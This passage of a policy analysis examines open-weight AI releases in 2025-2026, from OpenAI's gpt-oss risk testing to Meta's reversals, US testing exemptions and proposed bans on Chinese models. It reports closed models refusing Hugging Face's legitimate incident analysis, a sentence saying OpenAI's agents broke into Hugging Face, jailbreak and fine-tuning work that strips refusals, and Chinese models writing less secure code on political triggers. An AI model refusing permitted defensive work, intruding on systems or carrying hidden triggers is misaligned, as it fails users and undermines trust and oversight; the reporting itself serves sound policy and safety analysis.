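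The extra cyber training achieved little. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. They wrote that these findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". They also said that OpenAI put more emphasis on the comparison with existing models than it had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

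That reasoning is open to question, because when nobody can recall a model, its developer has more reason to be sure of its absolute risk, as well as the risk it adds. Wallace and colleagues partly concede this. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any single large step, and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

### Did the Chinese models change OpenAI's decision?

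OpenAI gave two safety arguments for releasing gpt-oss. An altered version of the model mostly scored below o3, which was itself rated below High, and similar Chinese models were already public. The first argument doesn't depend on China. OpenAI also didn't need the clause that lets it relax safeguards after a rival's release, since that clause applies only to models rated High or Critical.

The Chinese models therefore supported a decision that OpenAI could have defended without them. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI would have made the same decision in their absence. Wallace and colleagues name no increase in risk that would have stopped the release, and they describe OpenAI's final judgement as a wider process that also considered threats and safeguards.

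The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with the Chinese models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they also treated test scores as the only difference between models, which understates what gpt-oss added. The larger gpt-oss has about 120 billion weights and Kimi K2 about a trillion, so far more people could run and retrain gpt-oss. The researchers list ease of use among the factors they left out. For cyberattacks, they had no Chinese comparison and relied entirely on gpt-oss being no better than o3.

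Commercial rivalry is the more likely reason OpenAI wanted an open model. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That was six months before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The risk assessment could still have stopped the release, but it probably did not prompt the project.

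### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The plan said that the country needed leading open models "founded on American values", and that such models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left the decision to publish weights to each developer, and called for the government to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain and to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

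This was a change of attitude more than of law. A year earlier, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had advised against restricting open weights. The Trump administration's Action Plan also continued some of the measurement the agency had recommended, by assigning CAISI to evaluate frontier models, including those from rival countries, for national security risks.

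Washington had earlier removed one actual obligation. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so R1's release cannot have prompted it.

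Chinese competition may well have influenced the Action Plan, which appeared six months after R1 alarmed American investors. But the administration's arguments were about influence and market share. It did not claim that open American models had become safer to publish because Chinese ones were available. Of the three explanations, political and commercial rivalry fit the plan best. They are hard to separate because the administration treated American companies' success as a national interest.

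### Meta's return to open weights

Meta was once the leading American publisher of open weights, with its Llama models. In April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, as a closed service, citing safety concerns about releasing the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In July, Meta (2026) rated the updated Muse Spark 1.1 as "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta judged that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

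On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. On the same day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of American open models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and asked Washington to remove "hurdles" for American ones, such as limits on training data. He also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market.

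Muse Glimmer is weak evidence of how much risk Meta will accept, because the model is small. It has 30 billion weights, and Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap* compares it with similarly small models from Google and Alibaba. Muse Spark matters more, because Meta reversed a decision it had justified on safety grounds.

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), the company had added safety training because users can modify open models, and said the model had passed its release criteria. Publishing the weights removes the safeguards of a hosted service, so if Muse Spark 1.2 was as capable as version 1.1, Meta must have relied on the new training, a lower estimate of the danger, or both.

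Chinese releases could have lowered that estimate. Between April and October, Moonshot published Kimi K3 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Arab48 (2026) reports that, in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, but did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company compares each frontier model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other developers', to anticipate risks and decide which tests to run.

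A coding score would be poor evidence that Muse Spark Open adds no risk. It doesn't measure biological or offensive cyber abilities, or reflect that Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 need different hardware. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, while Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights. However, GLM-5.3 needs less memory than either, so Meta was not the first to release a powerful model that a small group could run.

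There is also some evidence against the idea that foreign releases changed Meta's mind. Fortune (2026) reported in April, three months before Kimi K3 appeared, that Meta hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark. By the time Meta published the weights, it had a stronger closed model to sell, Muse Wonder, so it had less to lose by publishing the older model than it would have had in April.

Meta also had commercial reasons to return to open weights. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Platformer, a newsletter on technology companies, observes that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match Meta's interests. For example, he favoured keeping export controls on advanced chips, and these controls hold back Meta's Chinese competitors in open models.

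Meta's framework offers a way to test these explanations. The company has committed to updating its published risk report if moving a model from closed to open materially changes the assessment, and its reports are to include results for comparable models. Meta's public statement that Muse Spark 1.2 met its criteria does not show what changed. A comparison of the model's assessed risk before and after the safety training, and with and without the new Chinese models in the reference class, would show this.

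### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, reports spread that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

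The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued against prohibition, saying that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find flaws a closed developer would miss. They asked Washington to expand access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also asked officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

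They never mentioned China or argued that American releases add little risk because Chinese weights are already public. They came closest when they warned that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. That is the ceding-ground argument, which concerns who supplies the models, not how dangerous they are.

Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, Microsoft and Amazon host them, and Meta and Mistral publish their own. The letter is therefore better evidence of commercial and political pressure than of a new assessment of risk, though this doesn't make its arguments wrong. The signatories were also trying to prevent new limits, so their success would not have loosened any existing ones.

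### Why Anthropic did not sign

Some critics accused Anthropic, which sells only closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never called for one. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and argued that barring American businesses from Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

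Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he disagreed about safety. The signatories said broad access helps defenders, while he thinks it is at least as likely to favor attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in a good case.

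Amodei proposed mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Alignment risks come from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Smaller models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Such tests could counteract the ratchet if the government also set a fixed standard for passing, but Amodei did not specify one. He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need Beijing's agreement.

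Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. A closed developer can respond to a bad test result by adding filters to its service, while an open developer may have to retrain the model or withhold its weights, so the same rule could burden Anthropic's open competitors more. This interest doesn't settle who is right about biology, where both sides relied mainly on argument.

### The August 2026 testing framework

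In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to examine certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 3 August the White House said it had completed the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

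The next day, officials told AI companies in a closed-door meeting that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* attributes this account to anonymous people familiar with the meeting. No known public White House text confirms the exemption. The White House had no immediate comment when reporters asked, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*.

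The White House framework for safety-testing AI models appears to exempt American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, although headlines about Chinese models gave the impression that American developers faced tests their rivals escaped. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American media reports, describes American open-weight models as exempt, and UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* describes an exemption for open-weight models in general. The framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and their developers submit them voluntarily.

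Whether developers must submit a model for testing thus depends on whether it is closed or open. According to Xinhua, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably have to submit models, while Moonshot and American developers of open models will not. Officials may extend the tests to open models that make a leap in ability. CAISI tests Chinese models despite the exemption, but it does so after release, when it is too late to withhold them.

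Exempting open-weight models is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can reverse an open release. The exemption could be reasonable if every open model were less capable than the closed models the government had already examined. Officials would then know roughly what to expect from open models, though not whether a particular one was more capable in one dangerous area.

Commercial and political motives are just as plausible. Technology companies had objected to curbs on open models in a letter 11 days before the meeting. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping within two months. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. There was also a practical obstacle, since a voluntary American programme has no power over a company in Beijing. Without the framework or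 a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons mattered.

The exemption is not known to have ended any earlier testing of open models. Voluntary federal testing before release began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their major new models. Under these agreements, it tested closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The 2026 framework increased scrutiny of closed models and apparently did not change scrutiny of open ones.

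### What remains closed

The strongest American models are still closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private, as Nolan notes. Meta now does the same with Muse Wonder. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

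The leading Western companies keep the weights of their best models private, but this is only weak evidence of caution. They sell access to those models, so they would have a reason to withhold the weights even if there were no danger. Chinese releases may have made Western developers more willing to publish models below the frontier, but they haven't led these companies to release the weights of their best ones.

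Limits on cyber-capable models are more informative, because restricting access costs the developer sales. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. After the Commerce Department's June order, Mythos 5 was available only to approved American institutions. The model stayed restricted even after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

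Someone who looked only at marginal risk might have relaxed those limits in September. A careful assessor could also have kept them, because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 may not be a real substitute for it. The accepted risk did not rise automatically when a strong Chinese model appeared. American limits on the most dangerous cyber abilities tightened in the same months that Meta and the White House became more favourable to open weights.

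## What would restricting Chinese models inside the United States achieve?

In August 2026 the White House left Chinese open-weight models out of its safety tests, but it did not decide whether Americans should be allowed to use them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already signed an order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. In November, two House committees proposed extending that ban to all Chinese models, and to contractors and critical infrastructure. Such restrictions can keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, but they barely hinder criminals, who can still download the weights.

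### The House investigation

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They began their inquiry in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents or written answers and briefed the committees. The committees also received classified briefings, met federal agencies and academics, and consulted leading AI developers, which have a commercial interest in the outcome.

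Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

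Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main coding model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Mint reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

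The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such use is, but two broader figures give some idea. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

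Both figures are poor measures of national use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, or download ten models and use none. OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run models on their own machines, which is why the committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" Chinese models' reach. But the data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around for low prices.

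A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. If closed models cost ten times as much per token on average, open-weight models with 60% of the tokens would receive only about 13% of the spending. Chinese models are clearly common in American business, but their share of use is unknown.

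### What Washington has done and considered

The DHS order against DeepSeek is the main federal restriction in force. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, and DHS published it on 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying, and must remove, DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on DeepSeek models. They can ask for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order doesn't cover national security systems, which fall under separate authorities.

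The many federal contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clauses must also make a reasonable search for DeepSeek products that they or their subcontractors supplied to the government or used in the work. They must report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not stop a contractor from replacing a DeepSeek model with Kimi or Qwen.

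The administration has also considered measures that would reach private companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four that officials discussed in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.
- The White House could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
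- Commerce could use its powers over domestic supply chains against the models.
- The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office could publish a warning that would discourage companies from using them.

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four, but support for them revived in July 2026 after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. One of Axios' sources said procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure were already having a "slower and more durable" effect than a ban. By early August the administration still had not decided how to treat Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

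Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List would probably not stop Americans from using its published models without a licence, though Axios' source expected it to. The House committees point out that the company Z.ai is already listed, yet the American company Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model in July. A listing mainly restricts what others may send to the company, and someone who downloads published weights sends it nothing. Listing more developers could hamper their purchases of American technology and make customers nervous, but it would not by itself make their weights illegal to use. In November, Commerce listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba alongside Megaspeed, a data centre company that Singapore is investigating over Nvidia chips, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026).

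The House committees want to go further than the DeepSeek order. Their proposals would bar federal agencies from running any model developed in China and contractors from using one in government work, though officials could grant waivers in a few cases. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, could not use one for high-risk functions. The committees would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on the models, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Other proposals include systematic testing of Chinese models and a national programme to develop American open-weight ones.

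To enforce such bans, officials would have to know which products contain Chinese models, so the committees propose an "AI bill of materials", in effect an ingredients list for software. For instance, a hospital buying a scheduling assistant could see that the vendor had built it on Qwen. If researchers later found a flaw in that version of Qwen, the hospital would know to check its assistant.

The list would depend on vendors being honest. A buyer can check whether a model file is identical to a published one by comparing their hashes, short codes computed from the files' contents. But fine-tuning changes the file and its hash, so this check would not have revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. The government would also need to decide how closely a model must be related to a Chinese one to be listed. A model fine-tuned from Qwen clearly belongs on the list, but the case is less clear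 for one trained partly on text generated by Qwen.

These proposals may not survive in their current form, because both chairmen are Republicans and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Agencies can extend procurement restrictions without waiting for the new Congress, because the DeepSeek order rests on an existing law.

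### Which danger does each measure address?

Supporters of restrictions worry that Chinese models will send American data to China, that they contain hidden faults or bias, that American companies will come to depend on them, and that criminals will misuse them. No measure addresses all four of these concerns well.

| Measure | Data sent to China | Hidden faults or bias | Dependence | Criminal misuse |
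|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using services run in China | Large effect | None on downloaded copies | Some effect | Very little |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal and critical systems | Large effect in those systems | Large effect in those systems | Small effect elsewhere | Almost none |
| AI bill of materials | Can expose services that send data abroad | Helps trace affected products | Shows how far it extends | None |
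| Liability for hosts | May make it worse | More checks, or fewer hosts | Some effect | Very little |
| Official warnings | Some effect | Some effect if specific | Some effect | None |

### Data sent to China

DHS based its order mainly on risks to data. It objected that DeepSeek stores information on servers in China, collects personal details when users open accounts, and could pass on what federal employees type. It also cited serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of these privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

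These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's app and API, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights that an agency runs on its own computers. Flaws in a phone app aren't evidence of flaws in the weights, either. According to IANS, the House committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

A government worried only about data could forbid sending sensitive information to any service run in China and still allow local copies of Chinese models. Operators would have to watch AI agents more closely, because an agent that can browse the web or run commands could send data out. They can block an agent's outgoing connections, and should do so whatever model it uses.

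### Hidden faults and bias

Hosting a Chinese model in America does not remove faults in its weights. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. That finding matters for a platform such as Cursor, whose customers put the code it writes into their own products.

A developer that trains a model to avoid certain subjects might unintentionally damage its work on prompts that mention them, so the result does not establish sabotage. A tester can measure the effect by having a model write the same programs with and without the political reference, counting the security flaws in each set, and repeating the test with American models. A business whose prompts never mention such topics may have little to fear from this fault, though it might still worry about triggers nobody has thought to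 test.

Jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to ignore its safety training, poses a different danger because it makes the model more useful to attackers. The House committees report that work costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. But OpenAI's researchers also brought refusals close to zero when they retrained the company's own gpt-oss, so the weakness comes with open weights, not Chinese origin.

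Jailbreaks that work through ordinary prompts are a bigger concern for businesses, because a customer could use one to manipulate a support assistant. Virginia's governor cited studies of DeepSeek's vulnerability to jailbreaking when he banned it from state devices in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Those studies predate all current models.

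The committees also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models. Uren calls this warning "handwavy", since any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. He is right that the warning could apply to any model, but origin can still matter because Beijing has more power over a Chinese developer than over an American one, and might have reason to ask for a hidden fault.

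The right level of precaution against an undiscovered fault depends on what the model controls. In software that runs a power grid, a rare failure could be disastrous, and a ban would be a small burden because few such systems exist. A bad summary of an Airbnb support call does much less harm. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' output as untrusted, checks model files against their hashes and uses several overlapping safeguards. For most businesses, these precautions are better than a ban, and they also protect against faults in American models.

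Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that companies will take such care. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as expecting them to "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash's answers are weak evidence against him, since a large technology company under congressional investigation has a strong incentive to describe its precautions favourably. A small water utility may have no staff able to take those precautions, which is a further argument for restricting models in critical infrastructure first.

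### Dependence on a foreign supplier

The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment despite a congressional warning in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

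Chinese models are often easier to replace than Huawei equipment, because a company can change models by changing software, while a carrier had to replace hardware at every site. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A supplier also has less power over a customer that already holds the weights. Moonshot could refuse to publish its next model, but it couldn't switch off Composer 2.

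Companies can still become dependent on a model whose weights are free. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving away weights to sell the products around them. The House committees add that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The longer a company builds tools, training data and staff skills around one family of models, the more it will be willing to pay to keep using them.

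A ban would reduce this dependence, but companies would have to pay more for models now. At the largest price difference the committees found, a start-up that spends $10,000 a month on a Chinese model's API would pay $300,000 a month for the same number of tokens from an American one. That is an extreme case, and a better model may need fewer tokens, but it shows why companies would resist. American open-weight models would be cheaper substitutes, but the best of them ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese models.

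Restrictions in federal contracts are a milder version of the same policy. They guarantee other suppliers some customers and leave other buyers free to choose. The effect could spread well beyond federal work, because companies that sell to both the government and private customers might drop Chinese models entirely rather than maintain two versions of a product.

### Why criminals would hardly notice

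If Congress banned American companies from running GLM-5.3, only people who obey the law would lose the model, and almost none of them were going to attack anyone. A ransomware gang abroad would still have its copy, or could download one from a site outside the United States and run it on rented computers. A criminal inside the country who used the model would be breaking another law, but that offense would be minor compared with extortion.

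The committees cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a DeepSeek model. American restrictions on using Chinese models in Airbnb's support assistant or a federal agency's software could not have prevented those attacks.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that bans can have some effect on criminals because they need download sites such as Hugging Face or cloud services such as Amazon's to get and run a dangerous model, and American law can reach both. Governments also ban guns and punish copyright infringement, even though some people break those laws.

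A ban on distribution would do more than a ban on use. An unskilled criminal who finds nothing on Hugging Face and cannot rent an American server may give up or choose a worse model, but more capable groups would not. Anyone who has the file can pass on perfect copies, so copyright is a closer comparison than guns, and pirated films remain easy to find. MacCarthy concedes that foreign facilities and customers are the real enforcement problem, and thinks solving it requires cooperation with other countries, above all China.

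His proposal also differs from the ones before Congress. He would ban any model that fails a safety assessment, wherever it comes from, and he opposes banning models just for being open. A rule aimed at Chinese models leaves an equally dangerous American one online. If the concern is criminal use, the law should restrict models based on their abilities.

### The case against a general ban

*Where the Weight Lies*, a Lawfare article by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell, and Chinmayi Sharma (2026), examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

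A law against Chinese models would first have to define which models count as Chinese. An American company made Composer 2 by further training a Chinese base model, and Multiverse Computing sells compressed versions of Z.ai's models under a Spanish brand. Congress would then have to choose what to forbid. A ban on selling products that contain the models would be fairly easy to enforce, because sellers are visible and have money to lose. A ban on hosting the models would require supervising cloud companies. A ban on possessing them would cover files on private computers, including those of researchers who study the models' faults, and officials could hardly check whether people complied.

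Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody can recall model weights that have already been downloaded. This objection defeats a policy meant to make the weights disappear, but it is much weaker against a rule for federal agencies, which can inspect their own systems and refuse to pay contractors who break the rule.

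Restrictions could also push small companies towards less trustworthy hosts. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough legal doubt to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He warned that if officials also scared off the large cloud companies, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers".

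The proposed liability rule carries this risk. No host can guarantee that a model has no hidden faults, so a cautious cloud company would stop offering Chinese models. A start-up that still wanted one could go to a little-known foreign host or to the developer's own API in China. Its data would then leave the country instead of staying on an American server. Holding hosts liable only if they fail to meet set security standards would avoid much of this problem.

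Critics also suspect that a ban would mainly protect the largest American developers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said these companies or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. Anthropic's chief executive denies that his company ever asked for a ban. Whatever the motives, a ban would remove the cheapest competitors from the American market. The House committees partly answer this objection by proposing to develop domestic open models at the same time, but a ban could take effect long before those models were good enough.

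Finally, cyber defenders would lose useful tools. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites the episode as a reason not to ban foreign open models.

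Some American developers already give verified security teams access to models that refuse fewer requests, and others could do the same. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and it may not want to send evidence of the break-in to anyone else. Any restriction that applies to private companies should therefore exempt security work and research, at least until an American open model can do the same job.

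### If Chinese developers stop publishing

In the closed case, American companies could keep the Chinese weights they already had. Airbnb's Qwen models would work as before, and a bill of materials would still help trace them. A general ban on these older weights would achieve less each year as businesses moved to better models anyway, and attackers would keep their copies too.

If China closed its best models, new dependence on them would be more serious, because an American company would have to use the latest model through a service that the developer or Beijing could cut off. China's draft export rules would encourage companies to run such services from China, because running a restricted model on a cloud abroad would require a licence. Prompts that now stay on American servers would then go to China, and DHS's objections to DeepSeek's service would apply in full.

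Hidden faults would also become harder to study. Researchers can test downloaded weights repeatedly and know that the model hasn't changed, but the operator of a service can replace the model under the same name, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro.

Restrictions on use would therefore be easier to justify and enforce in the closed case. The US government can obstruct the customer accounts, payments and network connections that a service needs, but it has no similar way to obstruct a copied file. Some users would get around the rules through resellers, but a bank or a hospital probably would not. Washington could prepare by basing its rules on where a model runs and who controls it, with separate limits on using Chinese-built models in the most sensitive systems. Airbnb could then keep running Qwen on American servers, and the rules would already cover a Chinese API if that became the only way to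 use Qwen's successor.

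## Should the United States supply its own open models?

Restricting Chinese models would hurt American companies less if they had a good American model to download instead. Supplying American open models has support in both parties. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants the world to adopt them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, also wants America to lead in open source, as Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. It is harder to find a model that can win users from Chinese developers and is still safe to publish.

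### What America has now

Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, publish open-weight models, but Uren thinks they are not as good as the Chinese ones.

Meta's own results partly support him. Muse Spark Open did better than Moonshot's Kimi K3 at using software tools but trailed it 76.4 to 85 on coding. Kimi K3 was three months old when Meta released its model in October, and Moonshot published K3's successor within three weeks.

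Price is harder to compare because the developer of an open model doesn't fully control what users pay. Many companies can host the same weights, and their competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The Townhall opinion column *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) cites Georgia Tech research that puts open models at about $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones at $1.86. Those figures aren't specific to Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3. Meta's model is the smaller of the two, but it isn't necessarily cheaper to run, because the cost of each token also depends on how many weights a model activates.

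American developers also attach more conditions to their open models. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion weights carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. It also complains that American releases are one-offs, so a company can't plan a product around the next one. Some of the largest American open models this year are adaptations of Chinese models.

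### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced H.R. 10152 on 27 August 2026. Its official purpose is to have the Secretary of Commerce support the adoption and use of American open models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved the bill five days after its introduction, in a session with twelve bills on the agenda, according to Legis1.

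The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to the use of American open models, work with companies to remove them, and assess models from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Commerce would publish them with a comparison of the foreign models and "qualified" American ones on cost, performance and adoption. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans describes the bill this way in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), which mentions no money for training models.

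To qualify, a model must come from US persons and not from an adversary country or a company that such a country controls. It is unclear whether an American model adapted from Qwen would qualify. Including such models could lead Commerce to promote Chinese technology under American names, while excluding them would shorten the list of qualified models.

The bill's last known step was the subcommittee vote. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. In *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times objects to a double standard in the bill, which promotes American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. Commerce could answer much of this objection by running the same tests on American and foreign models and publishing the failures of both. The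 comparison would also help buyers.

### Proposals that would pay for models

The House committees that investigated Chinese models in November proposed a larger programme, a national open-weight initiative. Qualified American developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to the outputs of closed American models for training. Federal agencies would then buy the resulting models, giving developers a dependable first customer. The committees also suggested a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The initiative remains a recommendation, and Congress would have to fund it.

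Access to closed models would be the most valuable part for a small developer, and the most contentious. It amounts to legal distillation, and Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it.

Hedlin would have closed developers voluntarily sell American open-weight companies the right to distill their models. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government sets standards for performance and safety and promises to pay any developer whose open model meets them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. If a start-up expects to spend $500 million on a model and gives itself a one-in-four chance of meeting the standards, the promised payment alone justifies the attempt only if it exceeds $2 billion. Hedlin therefore wants a commitment of tens of billions of dollars.

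At least one federal programme, the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, already promotes open-weight models. Hedlin would build on it by having agencies prefer secure American open models for work that needs a customised or self-hosted model. He gives no budget for this proposal.

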